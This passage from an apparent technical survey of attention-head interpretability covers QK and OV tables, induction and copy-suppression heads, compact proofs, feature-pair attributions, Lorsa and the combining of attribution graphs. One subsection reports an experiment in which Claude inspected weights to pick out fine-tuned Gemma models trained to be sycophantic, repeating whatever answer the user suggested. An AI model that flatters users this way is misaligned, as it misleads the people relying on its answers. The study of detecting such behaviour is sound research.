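The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, yet token 1 lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here 2. If they are all positive, tokens therefore raise their own logits on average, but some tokens can still lower theirs.

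### Heads that use the output of earlier heads

In a model with two layers, the second layer's heads also receive the output of the first layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three forms of this composition. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, and in K-composition it affects the keys. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, it affects the values, so the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. Two heads linked by V-composition act like one "virtual" head with the OV matrix W_OV² W_OV¹ and the attention pattern A²A¹, where 1 and 2 mark the earlier and the later head.

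The strength of K-composition between two heads is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Similar formulas cover the other two forms. The team subtracted the value expected for random matrices and found that most pairs of heads scored close to zero. The main exception was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. (A software bug distorted the original diagram of these scores, and the team later published a correction.)

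These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose "Durs" is followed by "ley" in a text, and "Durs" appears again later. The first-layer head attends to the previous token, so it adds information about "Durs" at the position of "ley". At the second "Durs", the induction head's query matches this information in the key at "ley", so the head attends there and makes "ley" more likely as the next token. If this explanation is right, the QK product through the previous-token head should match identical tokens, and the OV table should copy. Both had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, which are unlike anything in the training data.

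Composition scores are harder to use in larger models. After *Talking Heads* (2024) split the matrices of GPT-2's heads into simpler components, the scores recovered much of the known circuit for completing a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers could use the scores to find which heads communicate strongly, but the paper concludes that they can't yet identify a head's function directly from the weights.

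### Positions compete for attention

Elhage and colleagues described the one-layer model as an ensemble of skip-trigrams that one can read from the tables. The tables are exact, but the model isn't equivalent to a list of skip-trigrams, in which each earlier token would contribute the same amount whatever else the text contains. Softmax divides a head's attention among positions, so each token's contribution also depends on the other tokens.

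Attention depends on all the available source tokens, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose two positions have scores of 2 and 0. The first receives e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88 of the attention. Adding a third position with a score of 4 reduces that share to 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 54.6), or 0.12. The first position's score and its row in the OV table are unchanged, but its effect on the output is about a seventh of what it was.

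Models can exploit this competition to compute things that no list of skip-trigrams can. Suppose a model has to learn four texts:

| Text so far | Next token |
|---|---|
| same up : | up |
| same down : | down |
| flip up : | down |
| flip down : | up |

A list of skip-trigrams adds one number for the first word and one for the second, so the parallelogram constraint from the addition example applies. If d is the logit of "up" minus that of "down", then

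d(same, up) + d(flip, down) = d(same, down) + d(flip, up)

The left side has to be positive and the right side negative, so the list must fail on at least one text.

Two attention heads can solve the task. At the colon, the first head gives "flip" a score of 20, "up" and "down" a score of 0, and everything else −20. It copies "up" and "down" but writes nothing when it attends to "flip". If "flip" is present, "flip" takes nearly all the attention and the head has no effect. Otherwise the head copies the second word. The second head uses the same scores with "same" in place of "flip", and it writes the opposite of the second word when "same" is absent. The OV tables alone show that one head copies and the other reverses, but not when each does so.

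Some heads in trained models attend to positions where they have little effect. For example, when the induction heads in the two-layer model find no earlier match, they attend to the first token of the text and have no effect. Similarly, a skip-trigram table might describe what a head does in news articles but miss that, in code, the head attends to programming keywords instead. How closely skip-trigrams approximate a model trained on ordinary text has to be measured, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

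### What holds on every input

Two things survive the objection. In the simple one-layer model, the score for a given pair of query and key tokens is always the same. So is the ratio of the attention that one query gives to two positions:

Aᵢⱼ / Aᵢₖ = exp(score(i, j) − score(i, k))

In the numerical example, the first position gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention as the second, with or without the third. Adding 5 to every score for one query leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because attention depends only on the differences between scores. Entries in the QK table therefore aren't directly comparable between different query tokens.

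Even these claims need qualifying in most real models, because normalisation rescales the query. If it halves the query, scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the ratio of the attention weights falls from 7.4 to 2.7. In the first layer, the normalisation factor depends only on the token and perhaps its position, so an analyst can calculate it in advance, but in later layers it depends on everything the model has added to the residual stream.

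Position also affects the scores. The most common scheme, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It divides queries and keys into pairs of dimensions and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between two positions affects the dot product. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes the resulting matrix as

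W_QK,τ = W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K

where τ is the distance between query and key and R_τ is the rotation for that distance. A head therefore has a separate QK table for each distance. As a simplified example, take one pair of dimensions that rotates by 1 radian per token, and a query and key whose score would be 2 without rotation. The score is 2 cos τ, which gives 2 at distance 0, 1.08 at distance 1 and −1.98 at distance 3. The same two tokens attract at one distance and repel at another.

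*Retrieval and competition* (2026) studied a protein sequence model that predicts the amino acid methionine at the start of a protein. With RoPE removed, the isolated circuit predicted methionine at every position. The content of the queries and keys was therefore enough to produce the prediction, and only RoPE's rotation confined it to the start.

The largest gap between the toy model and real ones is that heads in later layers don't read token embeddings. In Anthropic's research update of July 2025, Olah restated the 2021 findings in terms of features. For a feature X that detects some property, let prev(X) mean that the previous token had the property, and let say(X) promote an output with it. The heads then work as follows:

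| Head | Where it attends | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head | Varies | X becomes say(X) |
| Previous-token head | One token back | X becomes prev(X) |
| Induction head | X in the query matches prev(X) in the key | X becomes say(X) |

This also explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, embeddings are roughly the simplest features of early layers, and unembeddings are roughly the say(X) features of late ones. The table from tokens to tokens is therefore part of a larger table from features to features. Deeper layers require the rest of that table, so later methods explain scores through pairs of features. Token tables remain most useful in the first layer, as in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), which studies how a model combines pieces of words, without running the model.

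### A head that suppresses copying

The best-known attempt to explain a head in a real language model from its weights is *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied L10H7 in GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that this head makes the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* found that it has a more general role. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

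In Olah's terms, say(X) in the query should match X in the key, and the head should then write the opposite of say(X). The researchers tested both the matching and the writing on the whole vocabulary. For the keys and values, they passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer, which still gives one fixed vector per token. For the queries, they used each token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token.

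In the QK table, 95.72 per cent of tokens had their highest score with themselves. The match was much weaker when both sides used token embeddings. This suggests that the head did more than match similar vectors, which could have explained the result because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In the OV table, 84.70 per cent of tokens had their own logit among the ten they lowered most. This pattern largely held in real text. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 per cent of cases.

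These figures don't show how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression. To find out, the researchers removed everything else from its direct effect on the output. They kept only the contributions from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and from each of these only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions diverged from the original ones, and compared this with the divergence when they replaced the head's whole direct effect by its average:

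share explained = 1 − (divergence with the reduced head / divergence without the head)

This came to 76.9 per cent on a large sample of web text. Restricting only which tokens counted left 95.2 per cent, and restricting only what the head wrote left 81.1 per cent. Most of the missing behaviour therefore lies in what the head writes.

The result is unusually general because it covers ordinary text rather than a single task. It is still an average, and it isn't based on weights alone, because the researchers ran the model to find the most strongly predicted tokens. A version that kept only the parts of the query along unembedding directions explained less. The researchers also say they cannot predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

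Copy suppression accounts for some of the redundancy that complicates patching. When the researchers disabled the main heads that copy a name in the name-completion task, L10H7 and a similar head had less to suppress, which explained 39 per cent of the compensation by later components. Multiplying the copying heads' OV matrices by later heads' QK matrices correctly showed that suppressing heads attend more to a name that earlier heads have copied, and backup heads attend less. But removing the name's unembedding direction from the input made little difference to most backup heads, so other directions, which a token table does not show, must carry much of the signal.

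### Proving a claim about every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and proved statements about all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, no MLP and no normalisation, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check the proofs by running the models on all of them. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

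In these models, the QK table is almost a rank-one matrix, with one component about 600 times as large as the next. The attention score hardly depends on the current number and rises by 1.236 on average for each step up in the number attended to. A number therefore receives about e^1.236 = 3.44 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. If the four numbers are 63, 60, 60 and 60, the 63 gets about 3.44³ = 41 times as much attention as each of the others, or 93 per cent of the total. The OV table then copies the attended number. Position has almost no effect.

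Softmax is less of an obstacle to a proof here than one might expect. The model prefers a wrong answer if that answer's logit exceeds the correct one. The difference between the two logits is a weighted average over the four positions, plus a term for the current number. Multiplying by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, doesn't change its sign. What remains is

Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ) · (vⱼ + c)

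where vⱼ is what position j contributes to the difference when the head attends only to it, and c is the direct effect of the current number. Each position now adds its own term. Replacing the other numbers in a sequence with copies of whichever is most misleading can therefore only make an error more likely. If the model is right on all such simplified sequences, it is right on the original. The researchers only had to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

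| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group, assuming the worst | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second row means the model provably gives the right answer on at least 95.3 per cent of all possible inputs. The guarantee is lower in the third row because the proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. When proofs treated the QK table as exactly rank-one, the guarantee was stronger for models whose tables were closer to rank-one, so the strength of a proof can measure how faithful an explanation is.

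That worst-case assumption also limits the method's scale. The rank-one description of the whole QK table has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the table's component matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large for the proof to guarantee anything. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't accumulate, and suggest arguments about typical cases as a possible alternative. They also worked with models that lacked MLPs and normalisation, and couldn't shorten the part of the proof about the OV table.

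Later work produced proofs for models that perform modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to proving results about larger models. It proposes building proofs from features that several layers share, but has yet to turn its analysis of attention into a formal proof. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, for one input and a bounded set of small changes to it.

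### Induction heads in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks, and it can use the text on both sides of each one. The standard explanation of induction heads can't apply unchanged, because in that explanation the query comes from the current token. In a masked diffusion model, the current token is a blank, and every blank has the same embedding.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models and found that earlier heads supply the information missing at the blank. One first-layer head writes information about the token to the left of the blank, and another does the same for the token to the right. Second-layer heads use both Q-composition and K-composition to match this information with the neighbours of other tokens. They split the attention score between the blank and the correct answer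 into one term for each pair of sources. In the induction heads of six models, the term in which one first-layer head supplied both query and key was between 2.7 and 8.3, and no other term reached 2.4. All else equal, a term of 2.7 multiplies the attention ratio by about 15.

These terms depend on where the first-layer heads attend as well as on the weights. Interventions still support the explanation. In the two-layer models, repeating a sequence raised the log probability of the right token by 3.5 to 3.9 nats, and disabling the left-neighbour head removed 2.1 to 2.5 nats of that gain. The OV table, which comes from weights alone, was mostly diagonal in a sample of 26 tokens. But over the full vocabulary, the head Catruna and Radoi examined raised the copied token above all others for only about one token in five. They had also replaced normalisation with constants and briefly retrained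 the models, so it remains open whether the original models use the same mechanism.

### Language models that read weights

People can't inspect every head of a large model by hand, but language models may be able to help. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small transformers trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. Each had four layers with six heads. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding, so Claude could not make token tables. Claude could do calculations on the weights but was not allowed to run the network.

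Each transformer had one clear induction head, and Claude included it in its answer in all 15 runs, often along with weaker heads. It computed composition scores and compared them with random matrices, and it referred to K-composition every time, although the prompt suggested none of this. In the Python model, it never found the strongest previous-token head, which was in the third layer, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first. It answered "English" in every run when asked what language the transformers were trained on. Kundu was replicating work by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra correctly named the copying heads and the languages of three similar models.

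Another of Kundu's experiments used three pairs of fine-tuned Gemma models with 270 million parameters. One model in each pair was sycophantic and had learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. This time Claude had the embedding and calculated OV tables for the heads. In one model of each pair, late heads copied answer labels such as "B" much more strongly than in the other. Claude identified the sycophantic model in all six runs, two for each pair.

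Claude was less successful at locating the behaviour. Kundu tested whether the heads Claude named attended to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model, and none met the threshold set in advance. These heads may still copy labels as Claude described, but Kundu did not test this. When Claude could also see attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself, it named different heads, and all of them passed the test.

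## Explaining where a head attends through pairs of features

Token tables don't explain the heads in later layers. Attribution graphs cover those heads, but they show only what a head copied, not why it attended where it did. This omission matters for some prompts, such as "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" directly to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad".

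In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added the missing information by splitting each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features and calculating which heads carry each edge of the attribution graph.

### The attention score as a sum over pairs

The first step, QK attribution, uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. An autoencoder writes the vector at the query's token as a sum of its active features, a constant and an error, and does the same for the key's token:

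x_q = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + b + ε_q

x_k = Σⱼ a′ⱼ dⱼ + b + ε_k

Here aᵢ and a′ⱼ are activations and d is a feature's decoder vector. The attention score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, so it can be multiplied out like any product of two sums:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms that contain b or an error

The terms add up exactly to the score, and the analyst sorts them by size. Suppose the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found the pairs below for the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue", but the numbers are invented.

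| Query side (activation) | Key side (activation) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (4) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (5) | 0.3 | 3 |
| "Mary" (4) | Name of an aunt or uncle (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | Names in general | | 1 |
| All terms with an error | | | −0.5 |
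| Score | | | 9.5 |

Two independent contributions increase the head's attention to "Sue". A single query direction paired with a single key direction could not produce this table. Because of the constant's contribution, the head attends more to names whatever the current token is.

In most models, the analyst also has to adjust for rotary positions and replace normalisation with a linear approximation. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split attention scores into feature pairs in a small model that plays the board game Othello.

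### Which heads carry an edge

The reasons for a head's attention matter only if the head contributed to the edge being explained, and the original graphs make this hard to determine. Each edge in those graphs sums over every path through attention heads between two features. At each layer in between, the source's contribution can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer, which makes 13³ = 2,197 paths across three layers and about 138 billion across ten, without counting the different tokens a path can travel through.

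Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of restricting each edge to a single layer of attention.

| Units in the graph | Why no path passes through two heads in a row | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders, whose features read at one token and write at another | A fixed combination of one layer's heads carries each feature | Errors accumulate from layer to layer |
| Autoencoder features on the output of each attention layer | Every path stops at a feature after each attention layer | Errors accumulate from layer to layer |
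| Autoencoder features on the residual stream at every layer | Every path stops at a feature after each layer | Contributions through MLPs are no longer linear |

They chose the third. For a source feature s and a target feature t one layer later, the contribution of head h to the edge, called its head loading, is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OVʰ v_s) · Aʰ

where a_s and a_t are the activations, v_s and v_t are the decoder vectors, and Aʰ is the head's attention from the target's token to the source's. The rest of the edge runs through the MLP and the residual connection.

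However, this choice brings back the entangled MLP neurons that transcoders replace. The new graphs explain more about attention than the old ones, but their MLP edges may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

### Aunt Sally and the right answer

In the "Aunt Sally" graph, a small set of heads carries information from "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" at the second "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from "Sally" being a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. To test the second source, the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only from the attention score calculations of the 3 to 10 per cent of heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

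The intervention needed so many heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When the team froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

The first "Sally" can only have such a feature if the model has copied information from the "Aunt" before it. Other heads do this, and their attention scores come mostly from pairing a "first name" feature on the query side with a "title before a name" feature, which also responds to "Mr.", on the key side. The content of the two tokens therefore matters too, whereas in the textbook account of induction the first head just attends to the previous token. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, although it should matter in a text with several titles and names.

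Features on the query side can be just as important. Given the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", Haiku predicts "grand", and a few heads carry the edges from "small" features to "large" ones. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead, such as "peu" and "faible".

The multiple-choice example asks when the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the original graph again contains little more than an edge from "B" to "B". QK attributions show that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the score comes from the constant on the query side, so these heads seem to favour correct answers at all times, though they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team weakened the "correct answer" features on option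 B and added them to A or C, and took the effect on the model's answer as confirmation.

This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it recognises the right year. The graph suggests that features for 1945 as the end of the war combine with features from the question, but error terms hide the rest.

### Heads that check whether a statement fits

Haiku answers yes to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found that similar features on "banana" contributed to the answer in both cases, but different heads carried them. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour given.

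The team calls the two groups concordance heads and discordance heads. Features for the colour are on the query side, and features for "banana" are on the key side. Pairing yellow with banana raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and pairing red with banana does the opposite. Concordance heads that attend to "banana" then signal that the property is plausible, while discordance heads that attend to it signal that the statement is discordant. An ordinary attribution graph would show none of this mechanism, because the decisive step is which heads attend to "banana".

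In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature, only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse an answer. Changing a no to a yes through concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing a yes to a no through discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

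The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The query side, at "23", has a feature for numbers that are 5 apart, which interacts with "5" or "6" on the key side. Again, the model doesn't seem to calculate the sum first.

Two examples can't establish what a head does in general, but the team also found evidence that doesn't depend on any prompt. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. If the same vector x is at both positions, the score is xᵀ W_QK x, and its average over all directions is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. Heads with mostly positive eigenvalues therefore tend to attend where the key resembles the query, and heads with mostly negative ones where it doesn't.

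Like the eigenvalue test for copying heads, this one describes only an average. It also doesn't explain why yellow and banana count as similar. The two would have to share some directions that the head reads. The researchers also needed the prompts to find the heads. They say more work is needed to establish which properties the heads can check.

### A table too large to read

The number dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ does not depend on the prompt (rotary position aside), so each head has a fixed table of weights, one for each pair of features. In principle, that table would show which pairs attract the head's attention on any text. An informal post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, calculated such tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B without running the model. With about 16,000 features, each head's table has more than 250 million entries.

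The author found the tables for where a head attends harder to interpret than those for what it copies. In one head, the strongest entries came in groups of four. A feature for legal terms and a feature for structured data each had a weight of 0.32 with itself, and the two mixed pairs had −0.33 and −0.32. The head might match passages on the same subject. But if the two features pointed in opposite directions in the space that the head reads, that single fact would produce much the same four numbers. The author also ignored rotary positions and the layer's MLP.

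Interference is likely here too, because a head in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, calculates its scores in only 128 dimensions.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of pairs by starting from a head's output. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that promote it most and, for each key feature, the 100 query features with the highest attention weights. They ranked these 10,000 pairs and turned the best into rules. One rule predicts that a certain output feature is active when the current token is "then" and "If" came earlier.

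About 100 rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and were still described less well. Ranking the pairs by their effect on a small set of texts found more of the cases where a feature is active than ranking by weights alone, but it also produced more false positives. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts on which a feature was most active with texts on which it was inactive, so it provides little evidence about weak activations.

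Another way to deal with the table's size is to study one property at a time. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of queries and keys that match in some property, such as both concerning fruit, and pairs that don't. They averaged the products q kᵀ in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference shows the directions in which the head compares that property.

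In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, these comparisons needed few dimensions. In Llama, categories such as fruit or animals took one dimension each. When the task was to recall which box held an object, the object's place in the list took two or three dimensions, and the object's identity took nine or ten. Swapping the fruit and animal parts of two keys moved much of the attention from one to the other, but not all of it, so the head also uses something else. The method measures this unexplained part of the score, but it only finds properties that the researcher thought to ask about. It also estimates the directions from a chosen set of prompts, so it needs more than the model's weights.

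### What the other positions do

Even a complete table of feature pairs would give only scores, and the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of other positions, because softmax compares them. Friedman and colleagues describe a feature in GPT-2 Small that responds to the end of a web address. Its rule requires "://" followed by "com". If the text also contains "twitter", that token draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens, so an accurate rule must include the absence of "twitter". Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that fitted a rule also contained such a distractor. When the researchers inserted distractors into other texts, each added copy weakened the features further.

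QK attributions cover this competition only indirectly. An analyst can calculate them for every position, including the negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. McDougall and colleagues had earlier dealt with the simplest case, explaining why a head attended to one name and not another by splitting up the difference between the two scores. This method is exact for two positions, but someone has to choose them.

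*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that works with the attention weight itself and uses no learned features. It splits W_QK into its singular directions, each pairing one query direction with one key direction, and splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after softmax and removes the strongest one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. A candidate that raises the scores of all positions equally has no effect on the weight, so it is not selected. For models with rotary position embeddings, ACC++ rotates the token vectors so that each head keeps a single W_QK.

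On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the resulting graphs for Gemma 2 2B had 215 edges on average. An earlier version of the method, which used a linear substitute for softmax and defined its signals less precisely, produced graphs with 7,086 on average. A language model could describe 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 per cent in Gemma, well enough to distinguish texts that activate them from random ones.

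ACC++ still explains one prompt at a time, and its results show why generalising from one prompt is risky. When Franco and colleagues gave the models the same task in several languages, the circuits largely reused the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. So a claim that a certain head finds the name may hold across languages even if a claim about the features that direct its attention doesn't.

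*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to account for competition between keys without using a prompt. For each query feature, it applies softmax across all the key features in the dictionary, treating each as a separate position. This identifies key features that attract attention from many queries. In a real text, however, only the tokens present compete for attention, and each has many active features, so the measure can't predict an attention pattern.

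### One behaviour, several heads

All of this treats a head as a natural unit, which it may not be. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, a model has more attention behaviours than heads, so one head takes part in several behaviours and one behaviour uses several heads. Neurons and features are related in a similar way. If the hypothesis is right, a head's table mixes unrelated behaviours and contains only part of each.

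Some of the evidence comes from the multi-token transcoders of Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*. Each transcoder feature can use any combination of a layer's heads. When the team allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more features linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A second experiment suggests that behaviours also extend across layers. An autoencoder trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. The team calls these results preliminary.

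The transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can show which heads work together but not why the heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues called this the biggest remaining question.

### Learning simpler units of attention

A better set of units might solve several of these problems. One option is to keep the feature pairs and learn which of them matter. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work that trained autoencoders with a mask over the pairs, much like Drori's mask over virtual weights. The remaining pairs give a shorter general description of the head, but training still has to start from the full table.

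Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the full table with a method they call QK diagonalization. It learns query features and key features in matched pairs, and lets each query feature interact only with its partner:

score = Σᵢ fᵢ(query) · gᵢ(key)

With 10,000 features on each side, this leaves 10,000 interactions instead of 100 million. The team trained the features to reproduce the attention pattern after softmax, so competition between positions affected the features. About a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reproduced pattern, and many were easy to interpret, such as one for surnames. Adding more features didn't help, and the team could not reproduce the patterns accurately with a small number of active features. It suspects that one direction on each side is too few, which would fit the "Mary Sue" example, and has moved on to features with several dimensions.

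A more ambitious option is to replace the whole attention layer with a wider one that has many simple heads. Jermyn and colleagues found some interpretable heads this way, but could not overcome problems in training. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made more progress with a design called Lorsa. Like a transcoder, Lorsa receives a layer's input and learns to imitate its output. Each Lorsa head reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and only the most active heads contribute to the output at each token.

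| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

Many of the new heads are narrower versions of known ones. One performs induction only for the word "you", and two of the original heads contribute to it about equally. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads, which is further evidence of attention superposition. Automated interpretability scores for Lorsa heads were about the same as for autoencoder features. Lorsa was better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and tied in the rest.

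Lorsa also shows how the two numbers in an addition problem reach the "=" token, which the analysis with virtual weights couldn't. On "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama carry the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for last digits from 4 to 6, and one for last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for the second number.

The table's last row shows Lorsa's main weakness. Lorsa heads copy in one dimension each, but groups of 64 or 128 share the same query and key weights, because accuracy fell when He and colleagues gave each head fewer query and key dimensions. Lorsa therefore simplifies what heads copy much more than where they attend. Most of its heads were inactive. The researchers also looked for Lorsa heads that work together across layers through their queries or keys, as in induction, but found none in their first attempts.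 Lorsa is also only a substitute for the model's own attention layers, as a transcoder is for an MLP. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead changes the model itself, training it further until it attends to fewer positions.

Since April 2026, anyone has been able to produce graphs that combine these methods. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a tool for this on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. The tool uses replacement models from OpenMOSS, the team behind Lorsa. For Qwen3-1.7B, it replaces both MLPs and attention layers, so the graph contains Lorsa heads as well as transcoder features. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. The announcement gives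 no figures for how closely the graphs match the model, and each graph still describes one prompt.

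## Combining the graphs of many prompts

A graph of one prompt does not show what the model does on other prompts, so several teams have made graphs for many prompts and combined them. Combining graphs takes little computation, but the result is hard to interpret because very different mechanisms can produce the same combined graph.

### Ways to combine graphs

Suppose a researcher makes attribution graphs for four prompts and finds these edges into feature C. The numbers are invented, and a dash means the source feature was inactive.

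| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0.5 | 50% |
| B to C | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| D to C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |
| E to C | 3 | −3 | – | – | 0 | 50% |

The union of the four graphs contains all four edges, while the intersection contains only the weak one from D. Ranking the edges by their mean puts A and B first and hides E, even though E has the largest effect on the first two prompts. Ranking them by how often they appear puts D first. A researcher can also cluster features that play the same role and combine the clusters. If A and B are two versions of one feature, the cluster "A or B" has an edge of strength 1 on every prompt.

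The union of the prompts' graphs grows with every prompt. A circuit built from it works only if the parts that some prompts need do no harm on the others, a condition that also matters for pooling parameter components. Taking the intersection instead leaves a graph that shrinks with every prompt and may end up empty.

All these operations require deciding which edges count as the same. Nodes are tied to token positions, but the seventh token of one prompt may have no counterpart in another. If all the prompts follow one template, researchers can match tokens by their role, such as "the first number". Otherwise they usually ignore position, which merges a feature's activity on the first number with its activity on the second. Edges also tend to be larger in some graphs than in others, so a few prompts can dominate a mean. Edges with opposite signs cancel, as they do for E. Taking absolute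 values avoids this but hides the signs, as it does in pruning.

*Circuit-Diff*, which compares a model's graphs before and after an edit to one fact, comes with a tool that settles these questions for paraphrases of the same prompt. Each feature has a score for how much its role changed. The tool adds up a feature's scores over all token positions and divides the sum by the prompt's median. It discards features whose activation rises on some paraphrases and falls on others. It then combines the scores Φ(p) from m paraphrases with a power mean:

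combined score = ((1/m) Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ = ½ favors features that matter in many phrasings, and ρ = 2 favors features that matter a lot in any one of them. A feature that scores 1 on each of four paraphrases gets a combined score of 1 with either setting. A feature that scores 4 on one paraphrase and 0 on the rest has the same ordinary mean, but it gets 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. The paper does not evaluate the tool, so nobody has shown that either ranking finds the features that matter for all phrasings.

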